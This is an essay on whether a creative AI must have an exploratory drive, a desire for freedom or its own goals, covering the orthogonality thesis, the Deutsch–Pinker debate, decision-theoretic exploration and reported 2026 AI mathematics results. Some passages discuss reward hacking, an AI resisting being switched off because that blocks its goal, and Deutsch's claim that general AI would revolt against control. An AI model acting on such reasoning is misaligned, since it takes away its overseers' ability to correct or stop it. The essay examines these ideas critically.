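# Does an AI Need a Drive to Explore or a Desire for Freedom, and Can Drives Be Separated from Its Task?

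## What does it mean to say that a machine has a goal, a drive or a desire for freedom?

People who compose music or look for cures tend to be curious, and people in general resent confinement. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) that did the same work would have to share these traits. Suppose owners assign one AI to compose a string quartet and another to find a cure for a disease. Each has to produce something new. What, if anything, must each system want besides completing its task?

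The psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist David Deutsch disagreed about whether a creative machine would have goals of its own in a December 2023 podcast conversation, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker said that people could set a machine the problem of finding a new melody or a new cure, and that it would have no wish to get up and walk around unless someone had programmed an "exploratory drive" into it. Deutsch replied that exploratory drive was irrelevant. He held that a creative system cannot be obedient and must be able to change its own values. Both were speaking loosely, and some of their disagreement may be about words, so we need to define the terms before we can tell how much.

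### Goals, rewards and policies

A *task goal* is what people have set a system to achieve, such as a finished score or a working drug. A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. The usual example of an instrumental goal is money, which people want for what it buys (Dung, *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, 2024). If the cure system tries to learn the shape of a certain protein because the drug will have to bind to it, learning the shape is an instrumental goal. If the system then finds that a different protein causes the disease, it has no reason to keep studying the first one.

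A system's task goal and final goal may differ. The composing system might pursue a good quartet for its own sake, or it might write quartets to win listeners' approval. As long as the listeners have good taste, an observer would have trouble telling which final goal the system has.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an everyday example of the same problem. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. An AI assistant that has seen only this choice cannot tell which, yet it should cook more vegetables if she enjoys them and look for healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

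Mistaking a means for an end can greatly reduce the reward a system gets, as Marklund and colleagues show with a model small enough to work by hand. This version uses the cure system and numbers chosen for illustration. The system spends most of its time on laboratory routine, which gives no reward. After an average of 100 steps of routine, it gets to run an exploratory experiment, which reduces its reward by 1 unit. If it moves on from the experiment, it reaches a cure worth 100 units, and then the routine starts again. A system that always moves on gains 99 units every 102 steps on average, or about 0.97 a step.

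Suppose the designers make a small error and score the experiment itself at plus 5, a twentieth of the value of the cure. By the mistaken score, moving on earns about 1.03 a step, while repeating the experiment forever earns 5. So the system that does best by the mistaken score never reaches another cure, and by the true score it loses 1 unit at every step, the worst average the model allows. This happens because the system cannot reach the cure often but can repeat the experiment without limit, so the same error might be harmless in other surroundings.

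The scores in this example come from a *reward function*, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The result is a *policy*, the rule the system uses to choose its actions in each situation. Marklund and colleagues' reward function assigns a number to every state of the world, and their policy assigns a probability to each action available in each state. One policy is better than another if it earns a higher average reward per step in the long run. For the composing system, the reward might be listeners' ratings of each draft, and the policy is the rule for picking the next note.

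A policy that earned high scores in training need not pursue either the score or the task goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps the abilities it acquired in training but pursues something other than the training reward. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats this as a standard topic in research on how such goals arise. If every listener who rated the drafts happened to love Haydn, for example, the system may have ended up pursuing resemblance to Haydn. Dung ties goals to rewards more closely, citing game-playing systems that found an exploit and moved in circles forever, collecting points without playing the game as intended. Dung suggests that in cases like these the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal.

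Dung can suggest this partly because the suggestion relies on a thin notion of a goal, on which attributing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour. But there may be no fact about which goal a machine has, or whether it has one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any system that produces outputs can pass for a system with a goal, since a reward function that assigns zero reward to everything is consistent with any behaviour. A further test is therefore needed, and a common one, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether it is useful to describe the system as having the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

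Researchers still measure goal-directedness. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested how far language models use their abilities towards a goal that someone has given them. Most of the models could estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did much worse when the estimate was one step in a larger task. This test measures effort towards a known goal, which is easier than finding out what unknown goals a system has.

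The thin notion of a goal is enough to make the opening question a real one. When we say that the cure system has a cure as its goal, we predict, among other things, that it will try another route if somebody blocks the first, but we imply nothing about whether it feels anything.

### Three things that "curious" can mean

A *drive* is a standing push towards one kind of behaviour, such as hunger, that persists whatever the current task. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes the drive of living things as an inherent urge to maintain, repair and reproduce themselves, refined by natural selection, and argues that AI systems have no such urge. An instrumental goal, by contrast, lasts only as long as it is useful. The two are easily confused. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used the term "basic drives" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will show unless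 someone explicitly counteracts them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) objects that the word "drive" suggests a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. Bostrom points out that filing a tax return helps most people get what they want, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

"The cure system is curious" may mean only that the system behaves inquisitively, reading widely and trying odd compounds. It may mean that the system has a built-in push to do so. A designer could install a crude one with a rule that makes the system test an unfamiliar compound one time in twenty, however poor the prospects. Or it may mean that the system values discovery for its own sake, as a final goal alongside the cure or in place of it.

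All three can look alike during the search, but they lead to different behavior once knowledge stops being useful. Suppose the system has found its cure, and the only archive it hasn't read contains nothing that could bear on the disease. A system that was inquisitive only for the sake of the cure has no reason to open the archive. A system with the one-in-twenty rule keeps testing unfamiliar compounds for as long as anyone leaves it running, but the rule gives it no interest in the archive. A system that values discovery would give something up to read the archive, perhaps computing time or a slightly better drug.

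Bostrom draws the same contrast in discussing information. Agents with many different final goals will value many kinds of information as a means. The standard measure, the *value of information*, is how much better a result an agent can expect from its best decision with the information than from its best decision without it. Information that will never affect a decision therefore has no value by this measure. Bostrom adds that the measure assumes knowledge has no value for its own sake. That assumption is false for a system that is curious in the sense of valuing discovery, so the archive has some value to such a system.

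### Three things that "freedom" can mean

Freedom can mean having many options. A system that composes music has more of it if it may write for any instrument, consult any score and discard any number of drafts. Pinker's image of a machine that wants to get up and walk around mostly illustrates this kind of freedom.

Freedom can also mean that nobody interferes with the system by stopping it, overruling it or switching it off. The writer Sam Harris gave an example in a 2018 conversation with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*. If people gave a machine the goal of curing Alzheimer's disease, Harris said, switching it off would be incompatible with its reaching that goal.

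Freedom can also mean choosing one's own goals. The cure system would have this freedom if it could decide that medicine was not worth its time and pursue something else. Heylighen calls humans *autotelic* because they set goals for themselves, by their own values. Heylighen describes an AI system as *allotelic*, meaning that it can at best form goals subordinate to one that a user has supplied.

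A machine can have one kind of freedom without the others. A composing system that can use any instrument, but whose supervisor halts it every ten minutes, has many options but suffers frequent interference. A system assigned to work on one disease for a year without interruption suffers no interference but has no say in its goal. Having freedom also differs from wanting it, and a system that wants it may want it as a means or as an end. The word "slavery", which Deutsch used in the conversation with Pinker, blurs many of these distinctions. Deutsch holds that a machine with fully general intelligence would be a person with rights, that forcing it to compute for its owners would be slavery, and that the likely outcome would be a revolt. But a slave suffers interference and also has someone else's purposes imposed on them. A machine might object to one and not the other, and Pinker asked why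 it should object to either.

### The orthogonality thesis

Pinker's question assumes that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, an idea Pinker traces to David Hume. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces it further back, to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take ends as given. A doctor, for example, does not choose whether to heal. Economics, control theory and statistics all start from an objective supplied by someone else. Russell is uneasy about this because people do change their objectives as they grow up, and these fields have no account of how an agent could do so rationally.

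Bostrom gave the idea its modern name and wording. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A superintelligence could thus have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity among the values that we can't simply assume a superintelligence will share.

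The thesis is about which minds are possible in principle, and Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may not be easy in practice. There are also minor exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Yudkowsky, who defends a strong version of the thesis, adds that making humans smarter may well change their values. The claim is that one could build agents whose values would not change in this way.

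The thesis settles less about curiosity than it seems to. If curiosity means valuing discovery for its own sake, it is a final goal, and according to the thesis a brilliant cure system could exist without it. But if curiosity is a built-in push without which the system would never have learned any chemistry, it belongs with the system's abilities, and the thesis has no bearing on whether a designer can leave it out. Dung argues that a critic of the thesis would have to show that a system cannot have or acquire certain abilities unless it also has particular final goals. Dung thinks the familiar objections fail to show this, but leaves open whether designers could train a machine to solve a wide range of real-world problems with just any reward function.

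Heylighen argues, on different grounds, that the thesis does not apply to language models. These models pick up human values from the same texts that give them their knowledge, and those values help them focus on what is relevant. Without such guidance, in Heylighen's view, any intelligence would face more possibilities than it could ever search. This does not support Deutsch, however, because Heylighen also denies that language models have any goals of their own, including freedom.

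### Necessary, or separable?

The dispute involves two questions, and an argument that answers one may not answer the other. The first is whether the drive is *necessary*, or whether a system could find the quartet or the cure just as well with no push to explore and no wish for freedom. The second is whether designers can keep the drive apart from the task. A drive is *separable* when a system could do its task as well without valuing the drive's aim for its own sake.

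A drive to explore might be necessary while a system is learning but not be part of what the trained system ends up pursuing, in which case it would be both necessary and separable from the task. A desire for freedom might be unnecessary but arise anyway if Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* holds, meaning that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful. Each sense of freedom also needs its own answer. The cure system may need to be free to consider any compound, and it may still be able to do so when people decide which disease it works on and when it stops.

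## Must a general or creative intelligence be free to choose its own goals?

Deutsch would reject that last arrangement. He thinks a mind able to consider any compound must also be able to ask whether the disease is worth its time, and that ruling out the question also damages the search for a compound. He makes this argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as generally as a person, and exempts the narrower programs that existed when he wrote.

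### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch's argument starts with how people learn from one another. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what the adult is trying to do. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for adjusting the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in, can't produce that guess, because it only applies to hypotheses somebody has already thought of. The child has to invent a hypothesis and then look for what is wrong with it. Deutsch takes this account of learning, conjecture followed by criticism, from the philosopher Karl Popper. He holds that all explanatory knowledge arises this way, in laboratories as much as in childhood, and would have to arise the same way in a machine.

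No one can specify the target of such a search beforehand. Popper held that there is no criterion of truth, so a searcher can't score each new explanation against a fixed standard and keep the best one. The searcher has to work out what would count as success along the way. Deutsch concludes that "objectives are ideas like any others", which a thinker creates and improves during the search. Fixing a machine's objective therefore puts some ideas out of its reach, which means the machine is not general.

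Suppose the owners of the cure system tell it to lower a certain protein in patients' blood because they believe the protein causes the disease. If the protein is only a by-product of the disease, a system that cannot question its objective will succeed in lowering it without curing anyone.

Deutsch uses chess as an example. The possible continuations from any position form a tree far too big to search fully, and a chess program has to find a branch that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design came from confining the program's search more tightly to the branches likely to get there. An AGI could learn to win too, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, invent a new game, or refuse to play. A chess program plays well because its designers have excluded the possibility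 of such ideas.

Deutsch wants engineers to aim for a DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". He thinks they will have to give up their usual technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Disobedience makes a poor testable objective, because a program trained to pass a test of disobedience would be obeying its training.

Deutsch also says that early humans had brains capable of invention for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing. He thinks this was because their societies used punishment and reward to make children conform, until adults could no longer imagine doing otherwise. This conjecture about how prehistoric people raised children would be hard to check. Even if it is right, it concerns children who feared punishment, and a training algorithm that adjusts a program towards higher scores may have nothing like that effect.

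The philosophical argument is stronger, but it proves less than Deutsch needs. In the blood protein example, the owners' mistake was to fix a means of curing the disease. A system that could return to the goal of curing the disease would avoid that mistake while still pursuing a goal people had given it. If the disease turned out to be two diseases with different causes, the system could revise that goal too and look for two cures, because its broader goal would be to make the patients well. Deutsch has to show that no goal, however broad, can stay fixed. Popper's point doesn't show this, because it gives a thinker reason to keep every theory open to criticism but no reason to question whether to look for better theories at all. The thinker Deutsch describes seems never to give up that aim.

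The claim that a general intelligence must be able to refuse its task may also be true only by definition. If "general" is defined to include this ability, the claim doesn't tell us whether a machine without it would write a worse quartet.

Deutsch has since accepted a test that would convince him a machine was an AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed it in a public conversation on 24 September 2025, described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. To pass, a future model, GPT-8, would have to work out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have failed to do for a century. It would also have to tell the story of how it did so, including "why it decided to work on that" (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*). Deutsch agreed to the test because he thinks human thinking is "primarily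 about choosing motivations" and only secondarily about acting on them, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

The test therefore depends heavily on the choice of problem, which a judge would find harder to check than any other part. A language model that someone had told to solve quantum gravity could still write a persuasive account of why the problem attracted it, so the judge would have to find out what the model had been asked to do and by whom.

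### Autonomy in systems that make music

Researchers in computational creativity, who build programs that compose, paint or invent, make a version of this claim. In *Creativity through Autonomy and Interaction*, d'Inverno and Luck (2012) hold that an agent is not truly autonomous if its goals come from outside. It must generate its own goals to serve *non-derivative* motivations, which act as its final goals. Two people may share the goal of crossing a river, but the one out for a walk looks for a bridge, while the one fleeing a wild animal jumps in. Agents' behaviour varies because their motivations do, and d'Inverno and Luck link creativity to this variation. They use the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to produce things that are new, surprising and valuable.

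This is a much weaker requirement than Deutsch's. Non-derivative motivations are in some sense innate, as hunger is, and nobody chooses to be hungry. An engineer could build one into a system. For example, a composing system could have a built-in taste for unresolved harmonies and decide for itself whether to satisfy it with a quartet or a song. This system would be autonomous by d'Inverno and Luck's definition, because it generates its own goals, but not by Deutsch's, because it can't reconsider the taste.

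Most music systems do not get even that far. *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems* (Bown and Martin, 2012) considers programs that improvise live with human players. A sophisticated one might develop its own musical concepts and set itself subgoals within them, but these would ultimately serve its designer's goals, so the program would not be autonomous in Luck and d'Inverno's sense. Bown and Martin warn that a programmer can easily satisfy this stricter definition on paper by labelling one part of the code "motivations" and another "goals", without improving the music.

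They also consider whether statistics could measure autonomy. One candidate is *transfer entropy*, which measures how much knowing one system's past improves predictions of what another system will do next, beyond what the second system's own past already allows. Suppose a pianist picks one of two notes at random on every beat, and a program repeats each note a beat later. The program's past doesn't help predict its next note, but the pianist's last note determines it, so the transfer entropy from pianist to program is one bit per beat. For a tape player it is zero, because the pianist doesn't affect the tape. But nobody thinks a tape player is autonomous, so autonomy must require more than freedom from outside influence.

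The result also depends on the timescale. What a passenger in a driverless car does from one second to the next does not predict the car's speed, but the destinations they type in over an afternoon predict very well where the car will be. Similarly, a composing system can decide every note of a piece while somebody else decides whether there will be a piece, who it is for and what kind it will be. If such a system composes well, then a composer needs freedom over the notes but not over the commission. More autonomy is also not always better, because, as Bown and Martin point out, listeners expect original music to keep some connection with the music they already know.

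Arguments about autonomy often confuse these two levels. In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, Giuffrida (2026) argues that intelligence depends on solving problems, that solving problems requires autonomy, and that intelligent systems therefore resist control. Solving a problem does require choosing one's next step, but it doesn't follow that a system that makes such choices will resist the person who set the problem.

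### Can a mind reflect on its goals and keep them?

Philosophers arguing about the dangers of AI have had much the same dispute. The standard argument that AI is dangerous combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but think they can't be combined, because "intelligence" means something different in each. The orthogonality thesis uses the word in Bostrom's sense, which they call *instrumental intelligence*. They argue that a machine that could escape human control would need *general intelligence*, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters.

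They illustrate this with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war.

People who fear a superhuman program whose goal is to win at the board game Go suppose it would realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. To have these thoughts, the program must reason about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't then also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they find this limit on its thinking arbitrary. A human brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reconsider that goal and give it up, so a machine that far surpassed human thinking should be able to do the same.

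If they are right, Deutsch has unexpected support. But Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could reflect deeply on its final goal and still keep it, no matter how deep the reflection. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible might wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should nearly always keep the goal it has.

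The exceptions are odd. In one, Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer that meets a stronger machine. The stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to protect a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximizer does. The maximizer agrees to change its goal because doing so leaves more paperclips.

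Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. But if "bad" can only mean "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone would not be bad, and an intelligent program will not conclude that it would be. On this view, people often change their goals because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any.

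Häggström admits that the reasoning is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. The argument would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to obey. Häggström doubts this but does not rule it out. Deutsch would presumably object to an earlier step, the claim that a mind must judge a new goal by its old one. If standards are conjectures too, a mind can criticise its goal by a standard it has only just thought of, as people seem to do.

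I don't think that rescues the stronger claim, though. Häggström can allow that some minds would change their goals in this way, because his answer to Deutsch requires only that a mind could be highly intelligent and keep its goal. Müller and Cannon's own example of a general who continually rethinks the battle, but never has to ask whether to fight for the other side, suggests that this is possible.

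### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

AI systems settled several famous mathematical questions in 2026, so we can check these claims against real discoveries. Each check depends on who chose the problem, who guided the work and what the system contributed.

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which is now called the *unit distance problem*. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives slightly more, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the maximum number of pairs would grow as *n* to a power that shrinks towards 1. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements give at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.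 The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős had used the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these systems well but had not expected them to matter for a question about points in a plane. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, giving it to the model in a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research. The model then found the number systems and produced the proof without human guidance. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

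The *Jacobian conjecture* is that if a map uses polynomials to move points around in space, and never folds or crushes the space around any point, then another polynomial map can reverse it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, who used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to look for a counterexample. The search produced one in July, a map in three dimensions that meets the conjecture's condition but can't be reversed because it sends three different points to the same place.

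In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao explains why blind search would have been unlikely to find the counterexample. A map of this size has three polynomials with up to 120 coefficients each, and those 360 coefficients would have to satisfy more than 1,300 equations at once. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map by computer. They note that Alpöge, in the announcement, credits Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the answer.

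The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers, is that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. In 2026, two people at Anthropic set Claude to work on it in very different ways.

Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

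Of these cases, this one comes closest to a machine choosing its own objective. Sumner had not asked for a better percentage, and the mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the approach offered no path to proving the hypothesis itself. Still, Claude found the result while attempting the assigned problem. Researchers who fail to solve a hard problem also publish what they find along the way, and doing so does not mean they have chosen a new goal.

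The proof of the full hypothesis came in November, and a person contributed much more to it. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge said after graduating in 2014 that solving it was his dream. Years of preparation enabled him to steer Claude. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge substituted a chain of mathematical transformations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that he has only a limited command of some of the mathematics they used. He has not published his prompts, so outsiders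 can't tell more precisely who did what.

### What is left of Deutsch's position

In the conversation with Pinker, Deutsch said that a creative system cannot be obedient. If creative work is new, surprising and valuable work, these results refute his claim, because the systems worked on what people gave them and found things that specialists had missed for decades. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re* OpenAI's Astra model, complains that the company published a list of solved problems without saying how many others the model had tried. That is a fair complaint about the model's capability, but a single success is enough to disprove Deutsch's claim, however often such systems fail.

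The essay's account of progress in AI is also out of date. Deutsch wrote that all improvement had come from narrowing what programs could think about. But OpenAI's model was a general-purpose one that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics, and its proof depended on a connection between distant fields.

Deutsch could reply that he was talking about explanations, and that a correct answer is not yet an explanation. The Jacobian counterexample fits this reply. Mathew told *Fortune*, in remarks repeated by Smithsonian Magazine, that it would be nice "to be able to tell a story" about it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen try to supply some of the explanation they say the AI left out. The unit distance proof fits the reply less well. The mathematician Thomas Bloom asked whether that proof had taught people anything new about the problem, and his answer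 was a qualified yes. He said number theory is far more relevant to such questions than mathematicians had suspected.

A better defence is that mathematics is unusually like chess. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, so the criterion of success stays fixed however unusual the proof is, while Deutsch's argument is about searches that have no such criterion. Finding a cure is somewhere in between, because a trial can show whether patients recover, but somebody has to decide which side effects are acceptable. Composing a quartet is even less like chess, because the composer may change listeners' idea of what a good quartet is. The 2026 results are weak evidence about that kind of work.

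These results are also no evidence that a machine can choose its problems well. Riemann, Erdős and the mathematicians who framed the Jacobian conjecture posed the questions, and other people decided to give them to a machine. OpenAI itself says that people choose the problems that matter. Marcus draws on a lecture in which Tao distinguished solving open problems from building theory, and saw no evidence at the time that AI could build theory. Deciding which questions are worth asking is a large part of science, and Deutsch is right that none of these systems had to do it.

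But none of them failed at it either, because nobody had asked them to try. A university could ask a model to propose ten new questions in number theory, and count ten years later how many had led somewhere. If the model chose well, that would show that a machine can choose problems on request. Deutsch could still insist that the motive for choosing must be the machine's own, but his claim would then be about what makes a machine a person and would no longer predict what it could discover.

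## Does finding something new take a drive to explore, or only exploration?

A system looking for something new has to try things that may fail, no matter who chooses the problem. A doctor who always prescribes the best drug known so far will never find out whether a newer one is better. Trying the newer one is *exploration*, which means acting to learn something even when another action is expected to give a better result now. Prescribing the best drug known so far is *exploitation*. Pinker described exploration as a drive that somebody would have to program into a machine. Decision theory gives another reason to explore, which applies to any system that doesn't yet know the best way to do its task.

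### What a piece of information is worth

That reason is the value of information. To calculate it, a system finds its best decision for each thing it might learn, averages the results weighted by how likely each case is, and subtracts the result it expects from deciding now. Analysts often measure the difference in money. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that when attitudes to risk matter, they may instead use the gain in expected utility or the most that someone should pay for the information.

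Suppose the cure system has an old treatment that cures 60% of patients and a new one whose cure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The new treatment cures 50% on average, so a system that had to decide now would choose the old one. If the system could learn the true rate first, it would switch only if that rate was above 60%. There is a 40% chance of this, and the rate would then average 80%, so switching would cure 20 more patients in every 100. Knowing the true rate is therefore worth an average of 0.4 × 20, or 8 extra cures per 100 patients.

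Health economists call this figure the *expected value of perfect information*. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to gathering evidence on medical tests, treats it as an upper limit on what further research is worth to a health system.

### Two treatments and a few patients

The true cure rate is unknown, so the system has to learn about it by treating patients. Assume it treats them one at a time, sees each result before it chooses the next treatment, and its only goal is to cure patients. If every rate was equally likely at the start, then after *s* cures and *f* failures the expected cure rate is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). The estimate for the new treatment starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one cure, and drops to 1/3 after one failure.

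With three patients, the old treatment yields 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 expected cures. Trying the new treatment first works out as follows:

- The first patient contributes 0.5 expected cures.
- If the treatment fails, the estimate drops to 1/3. The system gives the other two patients the old treatment, for 1.2 expected cures.
- If the treatment works, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the second patient gets it too. After a second cure the estimate is 3/4, so the third patient also gets it. After a failure the estimate is back at 1/2, so the third patient gets the old treatment. These two patients contribute 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.367.

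Failure and success on the first patient are equally likely, so the total is 0.5 + (1/2 × 1.2) + (1/2 × 1.367) = 1.783. This is slightly less than 1.8, so the system never tries the new treatment.

With a fourth patient, the old treatment alone yields 2.4 expected cures. If the system tries the new treatment first and it fails, the other three patients get the old one, for 1.8 expected cures. If it works, the second patient also gets the new treatment, with a 2/3 chance of a cure. After two cures, the system stays with the new treatment, and the last two patients add 3/4 + (3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 3/5) = 1.5 expected cures. After a cure and a failure, it returns to the old treatment, and they add 1.2. Following a first success, the three later patients therefore add 2/3 + (2/3 × 1.5) + (1/3 × 1.2) = 2.067. The total for trying the new treatment first is 0.5 + (1/2 × 1.8) + (1/2 × 2.067) = 2.433,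 which is more than 2.4, so the system now explores.

| Patients | Old treatment for all | New treatment tried first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | +0.033 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 3.087 | +0.087 |

The experiment always loses a tenth of an expected cure, because the first patient gets a treatment with an expected cure rate of 50% instead of 60%. The number of later patients who can benefit if it goes well varies. The calculation includes only cures, with no reward for novelty or learning, and one more patient is enough to make the system experiment.

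The system also stops exploring by itself. It always gives the last patient whichever treatment has the higher expected cure rate, because nobody remains to benefit from what it might learn. If the new treatment were known to cure exactly 50% of patients, the system would never use it, however many patients it had. But a system that valued discovery, and counted learning something about the new treatment as worth 0.15 of a cure, would give that treatment even to a single patient, who would then have a lower expected chance of being cured.

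### The Gittins index

Mathematicians call problems like this *multi-armed bandits*, after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown odds. They were considered unsolvable until John Gittins and David Jones published a general solution in 1974. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. An option's *Gittins index* is the guaranteed payoff that would be just good enough to make the decision-maker give up on that option. The best policy is always to choose the option with the highest index.

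In the treatment example, the guaranteed payoff is the old treatment's cure rate. The untested treatment is an equally good choice when that rate is 59.1% with three patients, or 61.6% with four. An old treatment that cures 60% is therefore the better choice with three patients but not with four.

The break-even rate rises as more patients wait for treatment. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives tables in which it is about 81% with 40 patients left and 86% with 80. If patients never run out, but each counts 1% less than the one before, it is 87%. The expected cure rate is still 50%, so the other 37 percentage points come from what the system may learn.

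The tables also show how persistent such a system would be. With 80 patients left, one failure lowers the new treatment's index to 68%, which is still above 60%, so the system tries the treatment again. A second failure in a row lowers the index to 55%, and the system stops using the treatment. An observer who saw only the second attempt might think the system was curious or stubborn.

An index can also favour a long shot over a safer experiment. Scully and Terenin give an example with boxes, of which the player may keep only one. One box is open and contains 10. Two are closed. The first has a 50% chance of containing 14 and the second a 20% chance of containing 18; otherwise they are empty. Opening either costs 1. If the player could open only one more box, the first would be better, with an expected improvement of 1 against 0.6. But the second has the higher index, 13 against 12, and opening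 it first gives a better average result, 11.4 against 11.3. This is because the safer box is still worth opening if the long shot fails, but the long shot isn't worth opening once the player has found 14 in the safer box. So a system with no taste for risk or novelty may still start with the less likely prospect.

### Behaving curiously without valuing curiosity

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argues that people who expect machines to be curious often confuse behaviour with motive. A capable AI will probably have to do much of what curiosity makes people do, such as noticing when something surprises it and studying the surprise until it can explain it. But it doesn't follow that the AI will feel an urge to do so or value discovery for its own sake, though Soares does not rule out an AI with something like a human drive.

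Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence without curiosity would not have to choose between adding it to itself and missing facts it needed, because it could also decide what to investigate by estimating how valuable the answers would be.

In their hardest case, someone notices discoloured earth, digs there out of curiosity, and finds treasure. It seems that no calculation would have led them to dig, because they had no particular reason to expect anything. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the hunch about odd patches is itself a kind of knowledge, which evolution built up from cases where poking around turned out to be useful. Another mind could study the same cases and adopt a policy. It might investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom,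 dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort, and revise the policy as results come in.

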